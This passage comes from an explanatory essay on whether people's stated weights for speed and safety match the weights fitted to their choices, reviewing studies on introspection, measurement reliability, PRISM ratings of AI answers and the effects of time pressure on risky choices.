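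Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person also takes more information than these three, because it has to specify how large each of the person's biases is and when it applies. They point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Researchers have to add assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, about which goals are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For the driver, a researcher might reasonably assume that less time and less risk are both good, that the driver usually picks the better option, and that the driver looks a certain distance ahead. A researcher who states these assumptions can at least change one and check how much the fitted weights change.

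### Foresight that changes with the traffic

Kim and colleagues assume that people look a limited distance ahead and that this distance changes with the situation. They tested the idea on existing data from two games, with 5,803 rounds from 52 people in the crossing game and 4,089 rounds from 47 people in a highway game.

In the highway game, players overtake other cars on a three-lane road and score points at a rate that grows with the square of their speed. At top speed they earn 144 points a second, while a collision deducts 200 points and ends the round. Collisions ended 72% of the rounds, but this rate largely reflects the game's design and is weak evidence of how the players drive outside it.

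The method trains two programs in competition: one controls a simulated player, and the other learns to distinguish that player's moves from a real participant's. The simulated player earns a higher reward for moves typical of the participant, and training continues until its moves are harder to distinguish. For each participant, Kim and colleagues trained four simulated players with the same reward but different amounts of foresight, from 2 to 10 moves in the crossing game and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. Beyond that range, each player relied on a learned estimate of what would follow. Another program then weighted the four players according to the situation.

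They tested the result on maps and traffic scenarios held out of training. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 0.549 with the standard method to 0.647 in the crossing game, and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the highway. Most of the gain in the crossing game didn't require the foresight to change, since a simulated player that always looked 5 moves ahead reached 0.610. On the highway, a fixed foresight reached only 0.654, and choosing the foresight once per round reached 0.675.

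The gains look smaller next to programs that copy people's moves without estimating any goals. One of these was right 69% of the time in the crossing game and 79% on the highway. Highway players pressed no key in 79% of the test moments, so always predicting no keypress would do as well as the copying program and better than the new method. Kim and colleagues' simulated players did come slightly closer than the copying programs to participants' success rates in each game.

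Kim and colleagues sorted the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, by position on the road and closeness of the cars. The learned reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. Someone who estimated participants' priorities from the reward alone would take them for people in a hurry, because in this model much of their caution comes from planning.

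The reward in the crossing game did not come only from the players' moves. The simulated players also received a bonus for finishing early and a penalty for collisions, both based on the game's own scoring, so the experimenters partly determined how much a collision mattered in the model. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, but two methods that share assumptions can agree and both be wrong. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of a player within one game, not as the player's true goal.

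The participants never stated how much speed and safety mattered to them, so the study can't compare stated weights with fitted ones. It instead compares foresight with answers to questionnaires on anxiety and impulsivity. In the crossing game, more anxious people's foresight varied less (correlation −0.295), but the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for their scores. On the highway, more impulsive people's foresight changed more when a car was near (0.423 after accounting for scores), though the measure of that change was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model. Everyone in the crossing game had the same 30-second limit, and Kim and colleagues suggest varying time pressure as a future test of the foresight measure.

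### Fear and limits in place of weights

A weighted sum isn't the only way to describe someone who cares about both speed and safety. Mahajan and colleagues model caution as a separate fear system that pushes towards retreat. Their model scores each move as follows:

- Retreating: (1 − ω) × Q + ω × expected pain
- Any other move: (1 − ω) × Q

Here Q is the learned value of the move, with rewards and punishments combined, and ω is the strength of fear. When ω is zero, only Q matters. Unlike the safety weight, ω can rise when outcomes are surprising and fall as they become predictable.

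Mahajan and colleagues measured safety as the total pain a simulated player suffered on the way to a goal, and efficiency as the number of steps it took. With a fixed ω of 0.5, the player suffered less pain than without fear but needed more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because avoiding pain made the goal hard to find. A changing ω kept pain nearly as low as 0.5 did, with far fewer steps. They tuned the changing ω to each maze, so the simulations show only that it can balance safety and efficiency well.

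In the experiment with shocks, people wearing virtual-reality headsets saw jellyfish of four colours and had to touch each one or pull their hand back. For two of the colours, nothing they did affected the chance of a shock until halfway through. Participants received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, while guessing would have led to about 120. The model with changing fear fitted their choices and reaction times best, although simpler measures of the same behaviour showed no significant bias towards retreating. Neither response was slower but safer, so the experiment provides evidence about caution but not about how people trade safety for speed.

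If caution does fade as people learn, a safety weight fitted to the first rounds of a game will be too high for the later ones. Practice rounds would help, as would fitting the early and late rounds separately. Mahajan and colleagues also acknowledge that a player with no fear system but more sensitivity to punishment might behave in much the same way, so here too the moves may not be enough to identify the mechanism.

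A driver might also set a limit on risk and go as fast as possible within it. Sarkar and colleagues compared this idea with a weighted sum, using their recordings of real traffic. In their version, a driver judges actions that aren't safe enough by their safety, and the rest only by how much progress they make.

The weighted sum fitted every encounter, but the limit explained about 70% of encounters at the intersection and between 57% and 100% at the roundabout and crosswalk, depending on how the researchers assumed drivers reason about each other. Limits predicted drivers' behavior in new encounters better at the crosswalk, while weights predicted it better at the intersection and roundabout. Perhaps drivers are less willing to trade safety for speed when a pedestrian is involved.

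The limits were also more stable than the fitted safety weights. The limits differed significantly between slower and faster vehicles in 42% of comparisons, while the weights did so in 72%. Many of the weights were close to 0 or 1, as though drivers cared about only one goal at a time. That may partly be an artefact, since the method fits the weights to make a driver's action look as good as possible.

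The route task makes it easy to tell drivers who have a risk limit from drivers who weigh risk against time. Someone who refuses any risk above 1% won't take the 2% route however many minutes it saves, while the driver with a weight of 70 will take it more often than not once the long route adds more than 7 minutes. Another test is to add the same amount of risk to both routes. Raising the risks from 0.5% and 2% to 1.5% and 3% doesn't change how the routes compare on a weighted sum, but it puts both over the 1% limit. The researcher should ask drivers with a limit for the highest risk they would accept, instead of asking them to divide 100 points between speed and safety.

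## Do stated weights match choices made without hurry?

A researcher can score the match between drivers' stated and fitted weights in at least three ways. These scores can lead to very different conclusions, so a claim that people do or don't know their own priorities means little until we know which score it is based on.

### Three scores that can disagree

A within-person correlation compares one driver's goals with each other. It is high when the goals the driver calls important are also the ones that influence the driver's choices. A correlation across people compares drivers on a single goal, such as safety. It is high when drivers who say they care more about safety also choose more cautiously. The last score is the share of new choices that the stated weights predict.

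Suppose three drivers divide 100 points between safety, speed and scenery, and a researcher then fits weights to their choices.

| Driver | Stated weights (safety, speed, scenery) | Fitted weights (safety, speed, scenery) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65, 25, 10 | 58, 32, 10 |
| B | 60, 30, 10 | 64, 26, 10 |
| C | 55, 35, 10 | 58, 32, 10 |

For each driver, the correlation between stated and fitted weights is above 0.97, since all three put safety first and scenery last in both columns. But the correlation across drivers between stated and fitted safety weights is exactly zero. Driver A's stated safety weight is 10 points higher than driver C's, but driver A is no more cautious.

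The reverse can happen too. Three hypothetical drivers who weigh only speed and safety might state safety weights of 90, 80 and 70 but choose as if the weights were 45, 35 and 25. The correlation across drivers is a perfect 1, because everyone overstates safety by the same 45 points. Within each driver it is −1, because each says safety matters more but chooses as if speed does. On the original pair of routes, the stated weights predict that all three will take the long one, but at a β of 5 they take the short one about two-thirds of the time.

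The within-person correlation is of little use with only two goals. If the weights sum to 100, it can only be 1, when the driver favors the same goal in both words and choices, or −1, when they don't. For example, a driver who gives safety a weight of 51 gets the same score as one who gives it 99, as long as their choices favor the same goal.

The share of choices that stated weights predict depends heavily on which routes drivers are choosing between. If the long route adds one minute and removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, any safety weight above 17 favours it. A researcher could replace the drivers' answers with random numbers between 20 and 100, still predict the long route for everyone, and usually be right. When the routes are harder to choose between, the share can be low even though the weights are right. A driver with a safety weight of 70 and a β of 5 takes the long route in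 the original pair 73% of the time, so even a perfectly accurate stated weight can't predict more than 73% of those choices.

The share of choices that stated weights predict correctly is hard to interpret on its own. It should be compared with how well the researcher could predict without the person's statement (the floor) and how well weights fitted to the person's own earlier choices would predict (the ceiling). In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the floor was 65%, so the 71% accuracy of people's written instructions was an improvement of only six percentage points.

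### Correcting for noisy measures

Both weights contain error, and random error pulls a correlation towards zero. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is real rather than error. It runs from 0 to 1, and a researcher can estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. The highest correlation to expect between stated and fitted weights is

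r_max = √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of fitted weights)

If the stated weights have a reliability of 0.8 and the fitted weights 0.5, drivers who knew their own priorities perfectly would still show a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. Researchers divide the observed correlation by this maximum to estimate what the correlation would be without measurement error. An observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.45/0.63, or about 0.71.

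A task with few choices can easily have a reliability of about 0.5. After 120 choices, the interval for the driver's fitted safety weight ran from 61 to 79, which implies a standard error of about 4.6 points and an error variance of about 21. If drivers' true weights have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100 and the reliability is 100/121, or 0.83. A task with 30 choices has roughly four times the error variance, so its reliability is only about 0.54.

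Researchers often estimate reliability from a single session by splitting the choices in half, fitting weights to each half, and correlating the two sets of weights. Because each set is based on only half the data, the correlation, r, underestimates the reliability of weights fitted to all the choices. The standard adjustment, 2r/(1 + r), turns a correlation of 0.33 into a reliability of 0.5.

Correcting for measurement error raises the estimate but doesn't make it more precise. With 100 drivers, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.59. Dividing by 0.63 widens the interval to 0.44 to 0.94, and even that assumes the two reliabilities are known exactly. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A near miss on the way to the laboratory could make a driver both claim to care more about safety and choose more cautiously that afternoon.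 This shared mood would raise the observed correlation, and the correction would then inflate it further.

Reliability can also differ between goals. In *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, people did the same food-choice task five times over 14 days. Their choices and their ratings of how healthy the foods were had excellent reliability, but their taste ratings had only fair reliability. People were rating foods, not stating weights, but the same problem could arise with speed and safety. If people's answers about speed vary more from day to day than their answers about safety, their stated weights for speed will match their choices less closely, even if they know both priorities equally well.

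### The older doubt about self-knowledge

For more than fifty years, psychologists have compared the weights people state with weights fitted to their judgments. In a method called policy capturing, a researcher shows someone many cases with varying features, records their judgment of each case, and uses regression to estimate how much each feature counted. The person then reports how much they think each feature counted. According to Chen and colleagues, Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1971 and Reilly and Doherty in 1992 both concluded that the two sets of weights match only partly, and that how closely they match depends on the measure used.

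In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson made the stronger claim that people have little access to the causes of their own judgments and explain them with general theories about what ought to matter. A driver who says "I went the long way because it's safer" may be giving the usual reason for taking a long route. That explanation will be right for most drivers, but not for one who was put off by a steep hill. A 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues showed that people can even explain choices they never made.

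If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a stranger with the same theories should explain a person's choices about as well as the person does.

### A hundred choices and nine attributes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this in five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options and then reported how they had made them. Two used hypothetical homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The other used real films, described by nine attributes such as plot and dialogue, and people had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Instead of facing a time limit, everyone had to wait 7 seconds before each choice.

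Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to "It completely determined my choices". They also ticked the attributes they had considered and picked the one they had used most.

Morris and colleagues fitted six models to each person's choices rather than assuming that everyone adds up weighted costs and benefits. One model was this weighted sum, and the others combined three shortcuts: using only one attribute, treating all the attributes one considers as equally important, and considering only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much. The weighted sum fitted best for only 40% of people. When the researchers simulated people with known habits, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

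The within-person correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two weights differed by an average of 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

About half the people choosing homes, but only 15% of those choosing films, used a single attribute and could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. Without these people, the average correlations fell only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People might also get a high correlation just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, but the results hardly changed when Morris and colleagues dropped every attribute to which a person had given almost no weight. When they kept only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so people knew the finer differences less well for films.

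Another worry, illustrated by drivers A, B and C, is that people could score well by reporting what is typical, for example if nearly everyone wants a big home and hardly anyone minds the traffic. The regression that Morris and colleagues ran on all the weights together partly addresses this, because it gives each attribute and each person a separate baseline. The standardized coefficients were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. Without the people who used only one attribute, they were between 0.43 and 0.58.

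The remaining two studies tested what a stranger could infer from someone's choices. Each new participant watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and clicked the option that person had chosen, after the same 7-second wait. These observers then reported that person's weights and, unlike the original participants, were offered a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The original participants were also better at reporting which shortcuts they had used.

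A good part of people's accuracy doesn't require special access to their own minds. For homes, an observer who watches the choices and knows what people generally want can achieve most of the same accuracy. The rest is harder to explain this way, and could come from introspection or from private knowledge, such as remembering that one hated living in a small flat. Morris and colleagues favour introspection, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched. They acknowledge that neither finding settles the question.

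For predicting behaviour, whether people know their weights before they choose matters more than how they came to know them. The study is less helpful on this point because participants reported their weights after making 100 choices, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A driver who has just chosen between 100 pairs of routes may have learned from those choices how much a minute matters to them. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak's job-offer experiment also suggests that choosing can bring people's stated weights into line with their choice. Both effects would make the correlation higher than if people had stated their weights beforehand.

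How well people's stated weights matched their choices varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Part of that variation is noise, because a correlation over nine attributes is imprecise, but nobody measured the same people twice to find out how much. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including reasoning ability and self-rated insight, reliably predicted accuracy. Researchers therefore can't improve the match by selecting drivers who say they know themselves well.

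### Why the older studies found less

Many specialists still share this doubt. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean guess was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The same experts predicted that 36% of people would correctly report all three shortcuts, and the results were 35% and 36%.

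One reason for the disagreement is that earlier researchers assumed everyone uses a weighted sum. If a driver only notes which route is safer and which is faster, and gives safety 60 points and speed 40, the driver will choose the safer route in all six pairs of the route task, whether it takes one extra minute or six. The logistic model will then estimate the driver's safety weight at close to 100, so the honest answer of 60 will look like poor self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues also point out that much of the earlier work used small samples of undergraduates and choices with nothing at stake.

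I don't think better statistics account for the whole difference, though.

 

Nisbett and Wilson were mostly concerned with influences that people wouldn't think to name. Participants in the home-rental task saw every attribute labelled in a table, and the questionnaire then used the same labels, so anything that swayed them much had to be on the list. The two views are compatible if people know how much they cared about the attributes they were looking at but are poor at noticing other influences.

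The route task resembles the home-rental task because drivers see minutes and collision risk in print. But in traffic, the width of the road or the car behind may affect how fast drivers go without their thinking of either as "safety".

### Priorities stated before rating AI answers

Chen and colleagues studied labels that were much further removed from what people judged, and their participants stated their priorities first. The data came from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023 from crowdworkers in 35 countries. The 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as creativity and safety, from 0 to 100. Each then held up to seven conversations. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 29,347 of these rated answers, from 21 models.

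To fit weights, the researchers needed a measure of each quality. They began with simple features of the text, which they call text proxies. For safety they counted phrases expressing caution, and for factual content they counted numbers and capitalised words. They also measured five features that the questionnaire didn't mention, including answer length.

Length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points, while cautious phrasing made almost no difference (0.05 points). The main test was whether people who gave a quality more importance also gave its text proxy more weight. On average across the seven qualities, each additional standard deviation of importance went with 0.09 more rating points per standard deviation of the proxy, which is indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.08).

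The proxies were poor measures of what people saw in the answers. Participants didn't find answers with more cautious phrases safer, and they found those with more numbers and names barely more factual. People who wanted safe answers therefore wouldn't necessarily have chosen the ones with more cautious phrases, so the results aren't good evidence that people don't know what they want from an AI system.

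Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, which profiled each model by how other participants had perceived it. They built the profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half. With this measure, the average coefficient was 0.93. People who cared relatively more about safety gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found safe, and the same was true of the other qualities. When the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to −0.06, so the result isn't just due to everyone liking good models.

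The profiles also have weaknesses. They describe a model's general reputation rather than the answer on the screen, and the seven qualities had an average correlation of 0.92 across models. After Chen and colleagues removed what the qualities had in common, the coefficient was 0.29, still clearly above zero. Averaging many people's perceptions also removes noise, which could explain some of the profiles' advantage over the text proxies. Even so, the same questionnaire answers that looked almost uninformative with one measure of the qualities looked informative with another.

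Participants' specific requests predicted how much weight they gave length, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't. After each conversation, participants could write comments, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation increase in such requests. The link held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations.

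This evidence is limited because the rules for detecting requests caught only about a fifth of them, and requests had no clear link with the weight on length in the same conversation. But the finding fits the argument for asking about trade-offs. "Shorter, please" specifies the feature that varies between answers, just as "4.7 minutes per percentage point" specifies what varies between routes. If someone says "safety matters to me", the researcher has to guess what would count as safe.

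### A match that predicts nothing

In PRISM, people's stated priorities were linked to their ratings but did not help predict which answers they would prefer. A model with no information about the individual ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding stated priorities lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points when Chen and colleagues combined them with the text features, and raised it by 0.02 points when they combined them with the profiles. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 points, from the written comments. A measure of which models a person tended to like gave an equal gain, but with more uncertainty. Using a more flexible predictive model for everyone gained 1.11 points.

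Personal weights had little room to improve accuracy, which explains much of this result. Even weights fitted to a person's past ratings, taken from their other conversations, didn't help, changing accuracy by −0.02 points. The median person had only six conversations, too few to fit weights reliably. When Chen and colleagues fitted each person's weights separately to two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.021 on average.

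People did differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they liked long answers. But in simulations of a dataset like this one, differences of the estimated size gave correlations between halves of no more than 0.044. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.021 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.04 for all of a person's conversations. If the stated priorities had a reliability of 0.8, even perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation across people of only about 0.18.

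This problem doesn't affect the coefficients of 0.09 and 0.93 in the same way, because Chen and colleagues estimated them from everyone's ratings at once. Noise in each person's ratings makes such a coefficient less certain but doesn't pull it towards zero, although noise in the questionnaire answers does. Researchers can therefore use a few choices per person to test whether stated priorities matter on average, but not to determine whether any one participant's statement was right.

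People's explanations were far more repeatable than their fitted weights. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite answer, and these ratings correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. The ratings closely followed how good participants thought the answer was on that quality, but barely followed the measured features. So someone can sincerely give the same reason every time without revealing what in the text produced the impression.

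### Weights that change between sessions and tasks

A mismatch can also arise because people's choices aren't stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices, usually about two days apart. Six of the choices came up twice in every session.

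On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the features favored different options. A fixed set of weights could therefore predict at most 80% to 94% of these answers. People who took longer gave slightly less consistent answers, even after Keswani and colleagues accounted for how hard each person found each choice.

The fitted weights also drifted. Models fitted to different sessions agreed somewhat less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Some people came to rely more on their most important feature, perhaps because they were tired or had made up their minds. Others kept shifting weight between features. Individually trained models made errors about 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for the most stable group.

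The recommended delay of a few weeks between the question about weights and the driving task also gives drivers' priorities time to change. Such changes lower the correlation between sessions just as carelessness does, and the reliability correction treats both as error. Fitting weights to two halves of the same session avoids most of this problem, and comparing the correlation between the halves with the correlation between sessions gives some idea of how much people changed.

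Participants who finished all five sessions also scored and ranked the importance of the features. The scores were furthest from the fitted importance among people whose answers were the most stable. These people used few features but claimed to have used more, though their rankings were no further off than anyone else's. The mismatch in scores seems to conflict with the home-rental results, where people who used one attribute could generally name it. The question format may explain the difference. Morris and colleagues let people pick a single attribute, whereas Keswani and colleagues had them score every feature on a seven-point scale, which makes it easy to give each one some weight. Keswani and colleagues report distances between the two sets of weights rather than correlations, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.80 correlation for homes.

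Weights can differ between two tasks even when neither asks people to state them. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, analysed six datasets in which people rated snacks one at a time and also chose between pairs of them. The importance of the snacks' attributes differed reliably between rating and choosing. Models that allowed for this difference better explained people's choices, response times and confidence.

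Ratings are still useful for predicting choices. In *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, people chose the food they had rated higher 77% of the time. But if a driver scores each route out of 100 and then chooses between routes, the safety weight fitted to the scores may differ from the one fitted to the choices, and a stated weight of 70 can't match both. The question about weights should describe the kind of decision the driver will make, and if either the unhurried or the hurried task uses choices, both should.

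### A baseline for hurried choices

None of these studies had people trade speed against safety, so none of their figures applies directly to that choice. The correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 come closest to a general answer about self-knowledge, but they were calculated within each person across nine labelled attributes, using weights that people reported after choosing. With only two goals, a within-person correlation shows only which one comes first.

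The nearest figures for the correlation across people are the coefficients of 0.43 to 0.58 among people who used several attributes. These aren't pure comparisons between people, and they rely on reports given afterwards. A similar or lower correlation would be a reasonable expectation for drivers who state their weights in advance, so 0.45 shouldn't be treated as a sign of poor self-knowledge.

A useful measure for prediction is the share of the possible improvement that a person's statement achieves. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people's instructions achieved two-thirds as much improvement as their own choices. In PRISM, no improvement was possible.

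The baseline therefore has to come from the same experiment. The same drivers should choose between the same pairs of routes without a time limit. The researcher should then report the correlation between stated and fitted safety weights across drivers, the average gap between them, and the share of new choices predicted, with its floor and ceiling. The average gap matters because the correlation would not change if every driver overstated safety by 45 points.

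Reliability must be estimated separately for each condition. Suppose the unhurried correlation is 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.8 for the stated weights and 0.5 for the fitted ones. If hurry makes the choices noisier and lowers the reliability of the fitted weights to 0.25, the correlation will drop to 0.32, even though the drivers' priorities match their statements as well as before.

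## How time pressure changes choices, and how to tell the changes apart

If drivers take the short, dangerous route more often in a hurry, it is tempting to conclude that they care less about safety under pressure. But at least five different changes could produce the same count of risky choices:

- Choices get noisier. The weights stay where they were, but choice consistency (β) falls.
- The weights change, so a minute saved really does count for more against a percentage point of risk.
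- The driver switches to a simpler rule, such as taking whichever route is faster.
- The driver plans less far ahead, as in Kim and colleagues' model of limited foresight, and overlooks a danger later in the trip.
- Delay costs more than it did, because there is now an exam to miss.

A higher cost of delay involves no inconsistency at all, because the driver is applying the same priorities to a different situation.

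### Three kinds of shortcut

A driver might give safety a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.3, and choose quite consistently, with a β of 10. In the original pair, the short route takes 4 minutes and carries a 2% risk, while the long route takes 7 minutes and carries a 0.5% risk. The short route scores 0.2 lower for this driver, who therefore takes it 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, of the time.

Suppose the driver now has two seconds to decide, and the share of short-route choices rises to 40%. This would happen if time pressure lowered β to 2 and left the weights unchanged, since 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and 1/(1 + e^0.4) is about 40%. It would also happen if β stayed at 10 and the weights moved to 0.54 for safety and 0.46 for speed. The short route would then be worse by only 0.04, and 10 × 0.04 is also 0.4. Repeating the choice between these two routes a thousand times wouldn't show which change had occurred.

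Offering a driver a poor shortcut, which saves little time and adds a lot of risk, can help tell noisier choices from changed weights. Suppose the shortcut saves 1.2 minutes and adds 1.8 percentage points of risk. On the scaled ranges, it gains 0.2 on time and loses 0.6 on risk. If time pressure only adds noise, the old weights still apply and the shortcut scores 0.36 lower than the long route. At a β of 2, the driver takes it 33% of the time. If the weights change instead, the shortcut scores 0.232 lower, and at a β of 10 the driver takes it 9% of the time. In 20 choices, the driver would take the shortcut about 7 times in the first case and 2 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the two apart in a single driver.

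A deadline can have an even larger effect. Suppose the driver has an exam in 6 minutes and arriving late lowers utility by 0.3. Of the original two routes, only the long one would make the driver late. The short route's utility is now higher by 0.1, and the driver takes it 73% of the time with the same weights and the same β of 10. A milder penalty of 0.16 would bring the share to 40%, the same share that the noise and the changed weights produced.

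The table adds the other two changes, both set to produce 40% in the original pair. The driver who uses a simpler rule takes the faster route automatically in 32% of choices and weighs both goals in the rest. For the driver who plans less far ahead, all the extra risk is on the second street of each short route, which the driver overlooks in 40% of choices. The table also includes a good shortcut that saves 4.8 minutes and adds only 0.6 points of risk. Every short route takes 4 minutes.

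| What hurry changes | Original pair | Poor shortcut | Good shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 3% | 73% |
| β falls to 2 | 40% | 33% | 55% |
| Weights become 0.54 and 0.46 | 40% | 9% | 93% |
| Simpler rule in 32% of choices | 40% | 34% | 82% |
| Second street overlooked in 40% of choices | 40% | 28% | 81% |
| Late arrival costs 0.16 | 40% | 3% | 93% |

Noise moves every share towards 50%, so it is the only change that makes the good shortcut less popular. A task needs a good shortcut to separate noise from the simpler rule, because the poor shortcut's share is almost the same under both, at 33% with noise and 34% with the simpler rule.

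The simpler rule and the shorter planning look almost the same in all three columns, but moving the danger to the first street distinguishes them. The short-sighted driver returns to 12% on the original pair, while the rule-follower stays at 40%. To distinguish a deadline from changed weights, the researcher can move the exam so that the driver has 10 minutes to get there. Every route is then on time, so the deadline's effect disappears, but the effect of changed weights would remain.

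### What a time limit does to risky choices

In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp tested three of these changes against each other: noise, changed preferences and simpler rules. In their first experiment, 43 current and former students chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds per choice and once with 2. The researchers based the 2-second limit on a pretest in which people took a median of 1.8 seconds to say which of two guaranteed amounts was larger.

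Participants chose the riskier gamble 36% of the time with 30 seconds and 40% of the time with 2. By that count, haste made them bolder. Olschewski and Rieskamp then fitted a model that scores each gamble by its average payout, plus or minus an amount for how widely the payouts spread. The person's taste for risk sets that amount, much as the safety weight sets what a percentage point of risk is worth to a driver. (They call this taste β and the noise θ, so their β is not choice consistency.)

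Under the tight time limit, almost everyone's choices became less consistent, and the noise roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.32. The average taste for risk hardly changed, though some people's rose and others' fell. Two other ways of modelling noise gave the same result.

The evidence that tastes didn't change is weaker than the evidence that noise increased. In the first experiment, the 95% interval for the difference in taste between the two conditions runs from −0.12 to 0.18. The average taste was only −0.39, so a fairly large shift is still possible. In a second experiment, with 60 psychology students, the interval was narrower and again included zero. Even if the average change was zero, some people could have become bolder and others more cautious, which would weaken the correlation between stated and fitted weights.

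The second experiment checked for noise with pairs in which one gamble was better for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their taste for risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people picked it 3% of the time without time pressure and 10% under it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, errors rose from 17% to 22%. The 17% error rate without time pressure suggests that people often found it hard to see which gamble was better. The equivalent for drivers is a route that is both slower and more dangerous, which should be easy to spot from two printed numbers.

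Simpler rules became more common too. Olschewski and Rieskamp considered three rules that compare one payout at a time and stop at the first clear difference. In the first experiment, the estimated share of people using such a rule rose from 4% to 23%. In the second it rose from 21% to 38%, but this increase could have been due to chance. The best-fitting rule compares the lowest payouts first, which usually favours the safer gamble. A simpler rule can therefore make people more cautious. Its effect on the driver depends on whether the rule is "take the faster route" or "take the safer one".

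After allowing for these rules, most people still seemed to weigh both payout and spread, but less reliably. The analysis assumes that each person used the same strategy throughout a condition, and Olschewski and Rieskamp acknowledge that other simple rules might have explained more of the choices.

One explanation for why haste adds noise is that people gather evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold, and they lower the threshold when they are short of time. In the simplest version of this model, β is proportional to the threshold, so cutting the threshold to a fifth would take the driver's β from 10 to 2 without changing what the driver wants.

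Noise could also explain part of the disagreement among earlier studies. It makes hurried people look bolder if they take the risky option less than half the time when unhurried, and more cautious if they take it more than half the time. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. In *Tempus fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found that time pressure had no effect on attitudes to risk when people could only gain, but made them more averse to risk when they could only lose. When both gains and losses were possible, people in a hurry became more averse to losses and also keener on gains, depending on how the choice was framed. A hurried driver might also respond to whichever figure stands out, so the screen should display the minutes and the risks with equal prominence.

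### People who run out of time

A time limit also changes whose choices the researcher observes. In *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2018), 379 people made two sets of 24 choices between lotteries, one under time pressure and one with ample time. Each limit covered a block of 12 choices, so people had to divide their time among the choices. Ninety people left at least one of the hurried blocks unfinished, even though an unanswered choice could bring them the largest possible loss.

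Those 90 people also chose differently from everyone else when nobody was rushing them. They spent 324 seconds on the unhurried set, compared with 221 for the others, and their choices had a higher expected payout. They chose lotteries with a prominent gain 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others.

Excluding people who miss the time limit can make time pressure seem to change choices when it hasn't. For example, if a quarter of drivers are careful and take the short route 20% of the time, and the rest take it 40% of the time, the average without time pressure is 35%. If the careful drivers miss the two-second limit and the researcher excludes them, the average under time pressure rises to 40%, even though no driver has become more likely to take the short route.

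On the early choices that everyone answered, people who later ran out of time did as well as they had without a time limit, and better than the people who finished. They lost this advantage later, when they had little time left. When one time limit covers a whole block of choices, a person may take their time over the first ones and rush the last, so an average over the block describes neither. For the driver, a limit on each choice is easier to interpret.

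Kocher and colleagues also list 15 earlier studies of time pressure and risky choice, which had conflicting results. Six may have this selection problem and six used weak time pressure, with one study in both groups. For several others, Kocher and colleagues couldn't tell whether one of the two problems was present. By their account, only one study, from 1985, clearly had enough time pressure and no selection problem. It is hard to meet both requirements because some people will miss any time limit tight enough to matter.

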